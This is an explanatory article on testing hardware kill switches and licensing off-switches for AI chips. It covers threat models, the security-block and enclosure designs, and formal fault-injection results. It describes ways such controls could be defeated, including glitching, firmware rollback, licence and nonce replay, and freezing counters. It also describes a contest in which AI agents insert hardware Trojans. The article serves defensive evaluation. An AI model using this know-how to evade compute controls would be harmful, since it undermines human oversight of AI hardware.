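# Testing hardware kill switches: attacks on firmware, voltage, clock, reset and supply chain, and what the tests can prove

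## What a hardware disable path is and who would attack it

A hardware kill switch is a mechanism, inside a chip or in the equipment around it, that can stop the hardware from working. Weaker versions are common. For example, a games console will not start a copied disc, and a phone will not load an operating system that its maker has not signed. Interest in switches that stop a whole processor has grown since October 2022, when the United States imposed broad restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. (AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units or GPUs, used to train and run large AI models.) Export rules govern the sale of these chips. After the sale, no widely deployed technology prevents an unauthorised person from using them, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a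 Washington think tank. The paper argues for building controls on unauthorised use into the hardware.

Software companies also use the phrase "kill switch" for emergency controls that halt AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several, including an OpenAI procedure that requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Unlike these controls, which act on programs and accounts, a hardware switch acts on the chip, whoever runs software on it.

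A hardware disable path includes every part involved in stopping a chip: the authorisation that permits the chip to run, the check of that authorisation, the stored record of what the chip has already used, the timekeeping, and the circuit that blocks operation, which may be small. An attacker who breaks one part may not need to touch the others, so testers attack every part, in a laboratory and with permission, to find out what resources a real attacker would need.

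### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an AI chip in a data centre needs fresh permission to run. An issuer, perhaps the manufacturer or a government agency, writes a short message called a licence. The licence names the chip, states how much work or time it permits, and carries a serial number so that nobody can use it twice. The issuer signs it with a secret key. The data centre's staff can deliver the licence over a network or on a memory stick, because the signature protects it either way.

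The licence reaches the security module, a protected circuit or small processor that runs the check and controls the block. The module verifies the signature with a public key the manufacturer fixed in the chip, for example in one-time-programmable memory, where bits cannot be cleared once set. If a single character of the licence has changed, the check fails. A valid signature proves only that the issuer once wrote this licence, so the module also compares the chip's identity and the serial number with the values in its own memory.

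Next the module marks the serial number as used and adds the new allowance to a stored counter. This record has to survive a power cut, because otherwise the owner could restore an earlier allowance by unplugging the chip. While the chip runs, the module reduces the counter or compares a clock with the licence's expiry date. The blocking circuit lets the chip's signals through until the allowance runs out, then blocks them.

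In the scheme that CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip counts the operations it performs and slows down or turns off when it has done the work that the licence covers. To take invented but realistic numbers, a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would use up a licence for $10^{21}$ operations in a million seconds of full-speed work, or about eleven and a half days. Idle time would not count against the licence. A licence with an expiry date would lapse on that date whether the chip had worked or not. An attacker would try to make the counter lose its count in the first design and to make the clock run slow in the second.

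The chip runs only if all of these conditions hold: a genuine signature, the right chip, an unused serial number and some remaining allowance. An owner whose genuine licence has just run out already meets every condition except the last, so he only needs to cause the module to get that one check wrong.

### Off commands, dead-man's switches and errors

A kill switch that depends on a remote "off" command, as most people picture it, works poorly against an unwilling owner, who can unplug the network cable or filter out the message and keep the chip running. A dead-man's switch stops the chip unless the issuer renews its permission to run, so blocking messages no longer helps the attacker. He has to forge a licence, replay an old one, freeze the clock, restore the counter or make the module skip the check.

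A dead-man's switch puts honest owners at risk. If the issuer goes offline, goes bankrupt or loses its signing key, every chip that depends on it will stop once its remaining allowance runs out. Delivering new allowances by memory stick lets chips work without a network connection, but they still depend on the issuer.

Designers choose separately what the chip does when something breaks. A path that fails closed stops the chip on an error, and a path that fails open lets it keep running. A dead-man's switch can fail open, although it sounds as though it must fail closed. The designers may have decided that the processor should keep running if the security module does not answer, perhaps to spare customers from crashes. An attacker who can stop the module from answering then does not need a forged licence. Errors that are rare in normal service, such as a corrupted counter, a half-finished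 write to memory or a malformed licence, matter here because an attacker can produce them on demand.

A tester therefore looks for two failures, a chip that runs when it should stop and a chip that stops when it should run. The obvious test is to try to keep an unlicensed chip running, but this measures only the first failure. A design could do very well on that test by shutting down at every flicker in the power supply, which would make it unusable in a data centre. Protections often reduce one failure by increasing the other. A glitch detector, for instance, senses physical disturbances and halts or resets the chip. A more sensitive detector will catch more attacks but also interrupt more legitimate work, so a test result that reports only the attacks caught is incomplete.

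### Four ways in

A firmware attack makes the check pass or keeps it from running, either by exploiting a flaw in the chip's built-in software or by reinstalling an older, validly signed version with a known flaw (a rollback). The attacker must be able to send data to the device or load software onto it. A server's administrator can normally do this, and a remote intruder sometimes can.

In fault injection, an attacker physically disturbs a chip so that it computes wrongly at a chosen moment. The attacker can do this by altering the chip's voltage or clock, or by using an electromagnetic pulse or light. Each disturbance is called a glitch. The attacker usually needs the hardware on a bench with instruments, and may also have to open the chip's package to use light.

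In a reset attack, the attacker restarts the device or cuts its power to clear, refill or corrupt the state that the disable path relies on, such as the counter of work done. The attacker needs control of the device's power or reset signal, and anyone who has the server in their own building has both.

A supply-chain attack alters the chip, its firmware or its keys before the buyer receives them. The lowest-level form is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit during design or manufacture. The attacker needs an insider, or control of a supplier, a factory or a shipment, but may not need access to the chip after that.

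Researchers have learned most of what they know about these routes from microcontrollers, ordinary processors, smartcards and consoles. The same classes of attack apply to AI chips, which also have firmware, power supplies, reset signals and long supply chains, but the measured success rates can't be assumed to. A large accelerator has far more circuitry, draws far more power and sits on a more complicated board than a smartcard chip, so a disturbance that reliably upsets a small device may not help an attacker against a security module inside a large one. The attack may also be easier on the larger chip, and only a test on the actual chip would settle the question.

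### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary cloud security assumes that the company running the data centre is on the defending side. The company locks the doors, checks the staff and watches the network, and it plans for remote intruders, hostile customers and the occasional dishonest employee. Some newer products also protect a customer's data from the cloud provider's own software, but their guarantees generally don't cover a provider that takes the server to a laboratory.

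A disable path has to work against a provider who may own the chip, the building and the power supply. The provider can try an attack ten thousand times without setting off anyone's alarm, cut every outside connection, and buy spare chips to ruin while learning. CNAS, writing as a proponent, acknowledges that commercial hardware protections are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that they would need significant hardening before anyone relied on them for this purpose.

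Hostile owners already exist. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled (L.A. Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony, adds that no company can stop the smuggling alone.

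Hostile owners differ in their resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states. They are best compared by attacker budget, meaning the money, time, skill and access they can put into an attack, including what they must put in again for each additional chip.

The commercial evader wants to sell or rent out computing power at a profit. His other costs are low. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, whereas investigators may need years to expose it. He handles hundreds or thousands of chips, so altered firmware that he can copy from one server to the next is far more useful to him than an attack that takes a specialist a week per chip.

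A well-funded covert group, such as a criminal organisation or a company with a secret project, can hire people who have defeated chip security before and buy or rent good equipment. It might accept fewer working chips and a high cost for each. Its weak point is the need for secrecy, because each specialist it recruits and each unusual purchase it makes could expose it.

A state has laboratories, intelligence services and often its own chip industry. It can destroy many samples to understand one design, and it can attack the supply chain by placing or pressuring an employee at a supplier. Besides evading disable paths, a state may want to trigger a rival's, and if it found a way to do so it could stop the rival's data centres. Tests for false stops should therefore cover state attackers, as should tests for unlicensed running.

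Ansari argues that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard against such adversaries, and proposes tamper-evident hardware on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states keep their nuclear commitments. The proposal suits a treaty under which states declare their data centres and admit inspectors. It helps much less with smuggled chips, because a broken seal deters an owner only if somebody will inspect it, and smugglers try to prevent that.

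### Whether kill switches should exist at all

In early August 2025, Nvidia declared that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a control that can disable a GPU is a single point of failure which hackers and hostile governments would try to seize, whereas good security uses many layers so that no one flaw can shut a system down. It adds that CT scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic management use GPUs, so a wrongful shutdown could do serious harm. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the user chooses and controls that feature. It likens a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

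CNAS, a proponent, argues that officials restrict whole categories of chips because they cannot reliably tell who holds an exported chip, which burdens honest buyers along with dishonest ones. In its view, a chip that needed a licence would be worth little to a smuggler, so the government could let more chips go to legitimate customers. Licence renewals would also oblige owners to keep their chips up to date, allowing manufacturers to repair new security flaws remotely. As precedents, CNAS cites Apple's iPhones, which block unauthorised applications through a hardware mechanism; Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised; and the "operating licenses" that already let some chip firms deactivate certain features remotely.

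Nvidia and CNAS both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. Nvidia cites it as an example of what happens when a government puts a control into hardware. CNAS cites it as an example of bad design, and cites Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the user and still restricts what the device will load, as an example of good design.

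Nvidia and the proponents are partly arguing about different devices. Nvidia's text objects to controls that are remote, secret and outside the user's consent. An offline licence with a published design is not secret, and it has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Nvidia's other objection, that such controls create a single point of failure, still applies. A thief who copied the key that signs the licences could license any number of smuggled chips, and an attacker who disabled the issuer could eventually leave honest data centres without licences. An error in the security module would be a common-mode flaw, defeating the protection on every chip of that model at once. The single point of failure therefore moves from the network connection to the issuer and the shared design, and whether that is tolerable depends on how well both resist attack. The proponents' precedents leave this question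 open. The iPhone is good evidence that a company can ship a hardware check in very large numbers, but weaker evidence that such a check would hold against an owner with a laboratory and a warehouse of far more valuable chips.

There is little to test so far. Ansari classes on-chip compute metering, the part that would count operations against a licence, as still requiring research and development, and cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototypes. Ansari also reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full implementation, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. One design, Petrie's embedded off-switch, would distribute thousands of small licence checks across the chip. Nvidia's H100 GPU already contains counters that track operations, and a regulator could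 in principle adapt them. Ansari considers that the weakest choice against a determined adversary, because firmware can reach the counters and their designers built them for debugging. CNAS recommends location verification, which it says industry could introduce immediately, and research for the more demanding mechanisms. It does not claim that licensing is ready.

### Location tracking, the law and company practice

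Companies and legislators have moved towards location tracking rather than disabling. Tracking reports where a chip probably is, but the chip keeps computing whatever location is reported. Any consequence, such as an inspection, a refused order or a prosecution, comes from people.

In the usual technique, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns after 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting its secret key and letting another machine answer in its place. Location tracking therefore depends on some of the same hardware protections as a kill switch. An issuer could also combine the two by declining to renew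 the licence of a chip that failed its location check, but this would require a disable path, which AI chips do not yet have.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence system. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the system dates from 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls. Nvidia will also continue to inspect sites in person after delivery. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system judges location from telemetry (operating data that the servers send back) and communication delay. Neither account describes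 a way for Nvidia to switch a chip off, so the requirement is compatible with the company's 2025 position.

Under the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, makers of advanced AI chips would have to keep track of where their products are and report any suspicion that prohibited users had obtained them, according to The Standard's summary. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. It defines the term broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, so the duty is to detect, and an audit could fulfil it without any change to the chip. Rehman, who disclaims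 any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, disputed in March 2026 whether tracking would work, calling the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The claim therefore rests on Foster's word, though Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it easier to believe. It concerns only tracking,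 not how hard a licensed off-switch would be to build or break.

As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

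## Design arguments and simulated faults before a chip is made

No AI chip has a licensed off-switch yet, so testers can't attack one in a lab. They can still look for weaknesses in a design on paper and, once engineers have written a circuit description, simulate faults in it. Mistakes are cheapest to fix at this stage because an engineer can correct a file, while fixing a flaw in the silicon usually requires the manufacturer to pay for a new production run.

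### A chip with thousands of small locks

The most detailed proposal comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Rather than put one security module in charge of the whole chip, he would scatter thousands of very small ones, which he calls security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Each block is a dead-man's switch in its own right and controls one simple but necessary piece of the chip's work. (An earlier proposal of his relied on firmware in existing chips, which would be quicker to introduce but might fall to a physical attack on a single point.)

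A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the circuit it controls does nothing.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number 128 bits long that it will use only once.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the issuer.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
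5. The block verifies the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for each operation it permits, and stops its circuit when the allowance reaches zero.

The controlled circuit might be an adder, or a routing switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If these circuits fail all over the die, the chip gives wrong answers and is useless for serious work. The wiring that carries nonces out and licences in needs much less protection, because an attacker who tampers with it still cannot forge a signature.

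A power cut erases the allowance, and a licence for an old nonce doesn't work with the next one, so the owner gains nothing by restarting the chip. The drawback for honest owners is that after every restart, each block needs a new licence before the chip will compute.

Petrie budgets under 40,000 transistors for each block, because a compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 36,000 (9,000 logic gates at four transistors each) and the rest of the block needs few by comparison. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the total. Petrie assumes they would take up the same share of the chip's area.

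He also calculates the risk that a block will produce a nonce for which the attacker already holds a licence. His footnote assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years:

$$10^3 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 5 \times 365 = 3.65 \times 10^{12}$$

The printed result is $36 \times 10^{12}$, ten times too high (it would be about right for 10,000 blocks a chip). There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about $10^{-26}$, not the $10^{-25}$ he gives. Both chances are negligible, so his conclusion still holds.

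The calculation depends on the nonces being random. If an attacker could bias a block's generator so that it produced only a million different values, the block would probably repeat a nonce within a couple of thousand, and the attacker could save old licences and reuse them. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

### The threats and the proposed defences

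The design is mainly meant to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker Petrie considers is a covert private project with about a billion dollars and good hardware engineers. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. He also requires that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate chips, spy on them or corrupt their results. The table summarises his list of attacks and defences.

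| Attack | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Reuse an old licence | A new nonce every time, either random or built from a permanent counter |
| Run work only on circuits that no block controls | Audit the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path |
| Glitch the check by voltage or laser | Thousands of separate targets, random timing, and glitch detectors that reset the allowance |
| Edit the circuit with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and rewires at microscopic scale | Features too small for common tools, security transistors packed against working ones, duplicate counters, shielding |
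| Extract secrets from the chip | Store none in the main design, and give each block different secrets in the variants that need them |
| Add a backdoor in design or manufacture | Audit the final design, then take apart and image a sample of chips |
| Break the cryptography | Use several algorithms, and some blocks with no cryptography |
| Steal the issuer's signing key | Require several parties to sign, and use different keys for different batches |
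| Destroy the issuer's signing key | Keep encrypted backups in several places |
| Cut off the issuer | Licences that last for days, with delivery by satellite or by hand if necessary |

These are arguments, not test results. Having many blocks helps against only some of the attacks, chiefly glitching, circuit editing and extracting secrets, where an attacker must repeat the work at each block. It doesn't help if the signing key is stolen, and chips already in use couldn't switch to a new key after a theft, because the matching public key is part of the circuit. If the designers overlook a path that no block controls, an attacker can use it without tampering with any block, so the layout audit may matter as much as anything inside the blocks.

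### Whether an attacker must defeat every block

Defenders of computer systems usually complain that they have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie contends that his design reverses this, because the attacker would have to get around every block without damaging the chip. Later in the same paper he writes that the attacker must disable the majority of the blocks, and the two requirements give very different results.

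Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attack on any one of them works half the time, independently of the rest. This success rate is invented and generous to the attacker. The chance of defeating all 1,000 blocks is $0.5^{1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. If the attacker needs to defeat only 501, the chance of defeating at least that many is about 49%. The number the attacker actually needs depends on how well software can route work around the parts of the chip that remain blocked. Manufacturers already sell large processors with faulty sections turned off, so some rerouting is clearly possible, but establishing how much would require an experiment on a real layout.

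The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each block and must succeed on all of them at once. In this design, though, a successful glitch could give a block a large allowance, which would keep it working while the attacker retried the others. If each round succeeded on about half of the remaining blocks, the attacker would need about eleven rounds on average to unlock all 1,000. Glitch detectors that reset the allowance would undo this progress if they detected the attack. Testers should therefore measure how long the effect of a successful glitch lasts, as well as how often glitches succeed.

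Independence is the weakest assumption. Thousands of blocks copied from one circuit description share every mistake in it. They may also share a power supply, a clock and a signing key. Let $c$ be the chance that the design contains a common-mode flaw that opens every block, $p$ the chance of defeating one block by itself, and $n$ the number of blocks. The chance of defeating the whole chip is then

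$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^{n}$$

With $c = 0.01$, $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1000$, the second term is negligible and $P$ is 1%. Raising $n$ to 10,000 makes no visible difference. The 1% value for $c$ is only an example, and nobody has measured $c$ for a security block. But the formula shows that after the first few dozen blocks, a designer gains far more by looking for shared flaws than by adding copies.

Petrie proposes giving the blocks different designs. Some would use different signature algorithms, including ones that should survive quantum computers. Others would avoid random numbers by building each nonce from a permanent serial number and a count of licences used. The count would be recorded in antifuses, which are memory bits that can be programmed only once. Daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 such bits. If three designs each had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were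 independent, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million.

However, they would not be fully independent. One team might write all three from the same specification and process them with the same software. They may also share hardware, since writing to antifuses takes a high voltage and Petrie expects several blocks to share the circuit that supplies it. Using several designs also raises the risk of false stops. If each design had a 1% chance of a bug that wrongly halts the chip, a chip with all three would have almost a 3% chance of such a bug.

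One variant uses no cryptography, and its arithmetic needs rechecking. Each block shares a secret of 10,000 random bits with the issuer, and each licence must include 50 of them. The nonce determines which 50. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper may have seen half the secret. Petrie reasons that the eavesdropper would still have to guess 25 bits, and that trying all $2^{25}$ possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year.

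That holds for an average request, but an attacker who can obtain a new request for each guess, perhaps by restarting the chip, will sometimes get one that asks mostly for bits he knows. He gets each bit right with probability 3/4, because he knows half of them and guesses half of the rest correctly. An attempt then succeeds with probability $(3/4)^{50}$, about one in 1.8 million, so at one attempt a second he would need about three weeks. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits is an easy fix that would raise the time to roughly 500 years. Reviewers can find this kind of mistake in a published design before anyone pays to manufacture the chip.

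Ansari objects that the budget of 40,000 transistors a block "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors, cryptography that takes the same time whatever the data, and random masking, which hides secrets from anyone measuring the chip's power use. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that such protections add to a chip's area, power use and design effort.

Masking applies only to the variants, since the main block stores no secret to hide, but every version of the block needs fault protection. In one circuit described below, fault protection made the control logic about 4.3 times larger. If an entire block grew by that factor, 10,000 of them would take up about 2% of an H100-sized chip instead of 0.5%. A manufacturer might accept that, or fit fewer blocks. The extra design work could be a bigger obstacle, since somebody must check that the protections work in every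 variant.

### One guarded processor in an enclosure

The main alternative puts the protection in one place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system called flexHEG, in which a single "guarantee processor" checks an AI chip's activity against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The rules could cover much more than a licence, such as how much computing a training run has used. If a rule required a current licence, the guarantee processor would act as the security module of an off-switch.

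Tamper-evident hardware depends on inspections. If an off-switch has to work against owners who refuse inspections, it needs a tamper-responding enclosure, which reacts to an attack at once. The enclosure's walls might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches or sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unplugged.

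If the system detected an intrusion, it would permanently disable the AI chip before the attacker reached the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: discharging capacitors through delicate circuits, setting antifuses throughout the chip, or igniting a little nanothermite, which burns very hot, on the chip's surface. Setting antifuses requires changes deep in the chip's design, whereas the manufacturer could add capacitors to a chip it already makes.

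False alarms do far more harm here than in the distributed design, because an enclosure that wrongly detects a drill destroys an expensive processor. In the distributed design, a security block that wrongly detects a glitch resets its allowance, and the owner asks for another licence. Heat also makes the enclosure harder to design, because Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and the enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or exchanging heat between two separate liquid circuits at the wall.

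Unlike Petrie's blocks, enclosures have a track record. Manufacturers have used them for decades to protect the small processors that hold encryption keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale had the top grade under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available. They also say it is hard to estimate what each additional device would cost the attacker, a cost that matters most for an owner with 10,000 chips.

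In Ansari's comparison of the two approaches, distributed blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip with no common barrier around them, while an enclosed processor is easier to harden but becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through such a processor would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne would reduce the dependence on one processor by running the same instructions on several and comparing the results, with a vote among three to settle disagreements. Identical processors would still share their flaws, as identical blocks would. A manufacturer could also combine the approaches, since Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences for his blocks.

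Neither would arrive soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work to displace unprotected chips at the leading edge of AI development. Parts added to existing chips would arrive sooner but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

The flexHEG proposals recommend open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the guarantee processor. Both are roots of trust, small security circuits that the rest of a computer relies on to check its firmware and keep its keys. Researchers have tested parts of both, so there is some direct design-stage evidence for the guarded-processor approach.

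### How testers inject faults into a circuit description

Engineers write a chip's design as code, and a synthesis program translates that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. The netlist is close to what the factory will build. To test how the circuit behaves under attack, a tester first chooses a fault model, for example that any one gate may briefly give the wrong output, or that its output may stick at 0 or 1. The tester then changes one gate in the netlist, simulates the circuit, records the outcome, restores the gate and moves on to the next.

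Each fault either changes nothing that matters, changes the output and sets off an alarm, or changes the output without setting one off. Only the third outcome helps an attacker. For a security block, the worst example would be a fault that unlocked the controlled circuit without a valid licence and didn't set off the alarm.

A plain simulation tries particular inputs, so it can miss a fault that does harm only with others. Formal verification closes this gap by turning the circuit into a logical formula. The tester makes two copies of the netlist, one intact and one with the fault, and feeds both the same inputs. Let $O$ and $A$ be the output and alarm of the intact copy, $O'$ and $A'$ those of the faulty copy, and $E$ the correct output. A program called a solver then searches for any permitted input that satisfies

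$$(O = E) \land (A = 0) \land (O' \neq E) \land (A' = 0)$$

If the solver finds one, the tester knows how the fault defeats the protection. If it proves that none exists, the protection holds against that fault, and the tester repeats the search for every other fault in the model.

Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, built a tool that does this and applied it to OpenTitan, using netlists from the project's own commercial design software. They chose the parts that mattered most for security, including the circuit for AES, a standard cipher, and the life cycle controller, which decides whether the chip may enter a debugging mode that exposes its internals. The AES control logic had no fault protection when they began.

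The table gives some of their results. An attack succeeds if it changes the circuit's output without setting off an alarm. In most rows, it must change the output to one particular wrong value.

| Circuit tested | Simultaneous faults | Combinations tried | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES round counter, unprotected | 1 | 18 | 55.56% |
| AES round counter, protected | 2 | 34,652 | 0.13% |
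| AES output signal, unprotected | 1 | 31 | 83.83% |
| AES output signal, encoded in three bits | 3 | 8,436 | 15.32% |
| AES control logic in three copies | 2 | 170,982 | 0% |
| AES control logic in three copies | 3 | 35,222,293 | 0.02% |
| Attempt counter, skip one step | 1 | 853 | 17.81% |
| Attempt counter, return to zero | 3 | 1,000,000 | 0% |

In the unprotected AES circuit, a single fault could change the number of scrambling rounds or release a half-finished result to software. Nasahl and colleagues designed protections, tested them with the same tool and contributed them to OpenTitan. With the protections in place, no single fault could change the round counter undetected in the state they checked, and neither one nor two faults could forge the output signal. The control logic grew from 211 gate equivalents (a unit of circuit area, roughly one simple gate) to 909 for the whole protected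 module, the factor of 4.3 used above.

### Where redundancy disappeared

The life cycle controller is the part of OpenTitan closest to a disable path. A user must present a secret 128-bit token to enter debugging mode, and the controller checks the token three times in succession. Nasahl and colleagues injected between 310 and 349 single faults into each check and found none that let a user through without the token. An attacker would have to flip seven bits at once to skip the checks altogether, as the designers intended.

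The controller also erases the chip's flash memory before it opens the debugging mode. The designers had encoded the "erase" command in four bits so that an attacker would need four faults to suppress it, but the tool found that two were enough. To save space, the synthesis program had merged each pair of bits that always held equal values into one bit. Instructing the program to leave those bits alone fixed the problem. In another test, a different synthesis program with aggressive settings reduced the protection of the AES control logic from three faults to two.

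Petrie suggests giving each security block several redundant counters for its allowance, so that a single circuit edit would not be enough to bypass it. Synthesis programs tend to merge counters that always hold the same number, so a tester would have to examine the netlist. The original code would still show every counter, even if some had been merged.

The result most relevant to a licence concerns the attempt counter. OpenTitan locks after 24 changes of life cycle state. Three bits have to change between the last two counts, so an attacker should need three faults to prevent the step. The tool found that one was enough, because a single gate drove all three of the gates behind those bits, which is a common-mode flaw. Nasahl and colleagues considered it impractical to exploit, since it would give an attacker only one extra attempt. Resetting the counter to zero would help an attacker far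 more, but the encoding requires hundreds of bits to change for that. They found no success among a million combinations of three faults, though this appears to be a sample, because 853 single faults can form about 100 million such combinations.

The same flaw would do more damage in a licensing scheme. In the variant that builds its nonces from a count of used licences, an attacker who could stop the count from rising could present the old licence again every month and never need a new one. OpenTitan's designers could tolerate a weakness that would defeat this kind of block, so a good result for a component in one product doesn't show that it is safe in another.

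### What a proof leaves out

Nasahl and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee covers only the faults, circuit and states that the tester has specified. Within those limits, the tool cannot miss a successful attack. The triplicated AES control logic withstood every combination of one or two faults, but some combinations of three succeeded. A certificate that read "proved secure against two faults" would be accurate, but it would give no assurance against an attacker who could cause three.

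Testers can't keep raising the number of faults they try together, because the run time grows too quickly. For that circuit, trying the single faults took about four and a half minutes, the pairs took an hour, and the sets of three took more than 38 hours on a larger machine with 72 processor cores. Petrie's signature checker would be about 25 times bigger, so it would have about 16,000 times as many sets of three, and trying them at the same speed would take about 70 years. A tester would have to limit the run to the most sensitive parts, such as the final comparison, the allowance counter and the switch they control, and rely on other evidence for the rest.

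The results also depend on which states are checked. Nasahl and colleagues checked the protected round counter at only one step, from 1 to 2, which they considered enough to show that synthesis had not removed the protection. In a loosely specified run on the triplicated logic, the tool reported that a single fault could succeed by corrupting a register that all three copies read. They treated this as a false alarm and held two more inputs constant, after which the tool no longer reported the attack. They may well be right, but an outside reviewer of an off-switch would want to see the reasons for every such exclusion, because an owner with physical control may be able to put a chip into states that never occur in normal use.

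A netlist describes a chip's gates and wires but not its power supply, temperature or the distances between parts. An attacker who lowers the chip's voltage may disturb hundreds of gates at once, which a model of one or two faulty gates does not represent. Testers need laboratory experiments on finished chips to learn which fault models are realistic. The tool also does not cover attacks that leave the output unchanged and work by revealing whether a fault had any effect. These attacks can expose secret keys, so they are a greater threat to an enclosed processor that stores such keys than to a block that holds only a public key.

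The method can easily be applied to an AI chip's security module, since that module would also pass through a netlist, but the percentages describe only particular circuits in OpenTitan. If a manufacturer used OpenTitan as its guarantee processor, the results for those circuits would be a reasonable starting point. Because the protections disappeared during synthesis, the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests after its own synthesis, which would use different software and a different factory's library of gates.

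### Language models as design testers

A formal tool checks the properties an engineer specifies. Researchers have recently begun using large language models before that step, to find suspicious places in a design. *Mjolnir* (2026), for example, describes agents that find and reproduce flaws in root-of-trust firmware and circuit code.

The Design Automation Conference (DAC), a large annual meeting of chip designers, was to host a contest for such agents in Long Beach, California, on 26 July 2026. According to SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026), the entrants' agents had to find security flaws in chip designs, insert working hardware Trojans and defeat schemes that disguise a netlist. The judges were to score success rate, independence from human help, performance across several targets, originality and the quality of a live display. The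 contest is evidence that specialists take automated attacks on chip designs seriously, but it does not yet show how well the attacks work, because the organisers, a group at Texas A&M University, list no winners or success rates there.

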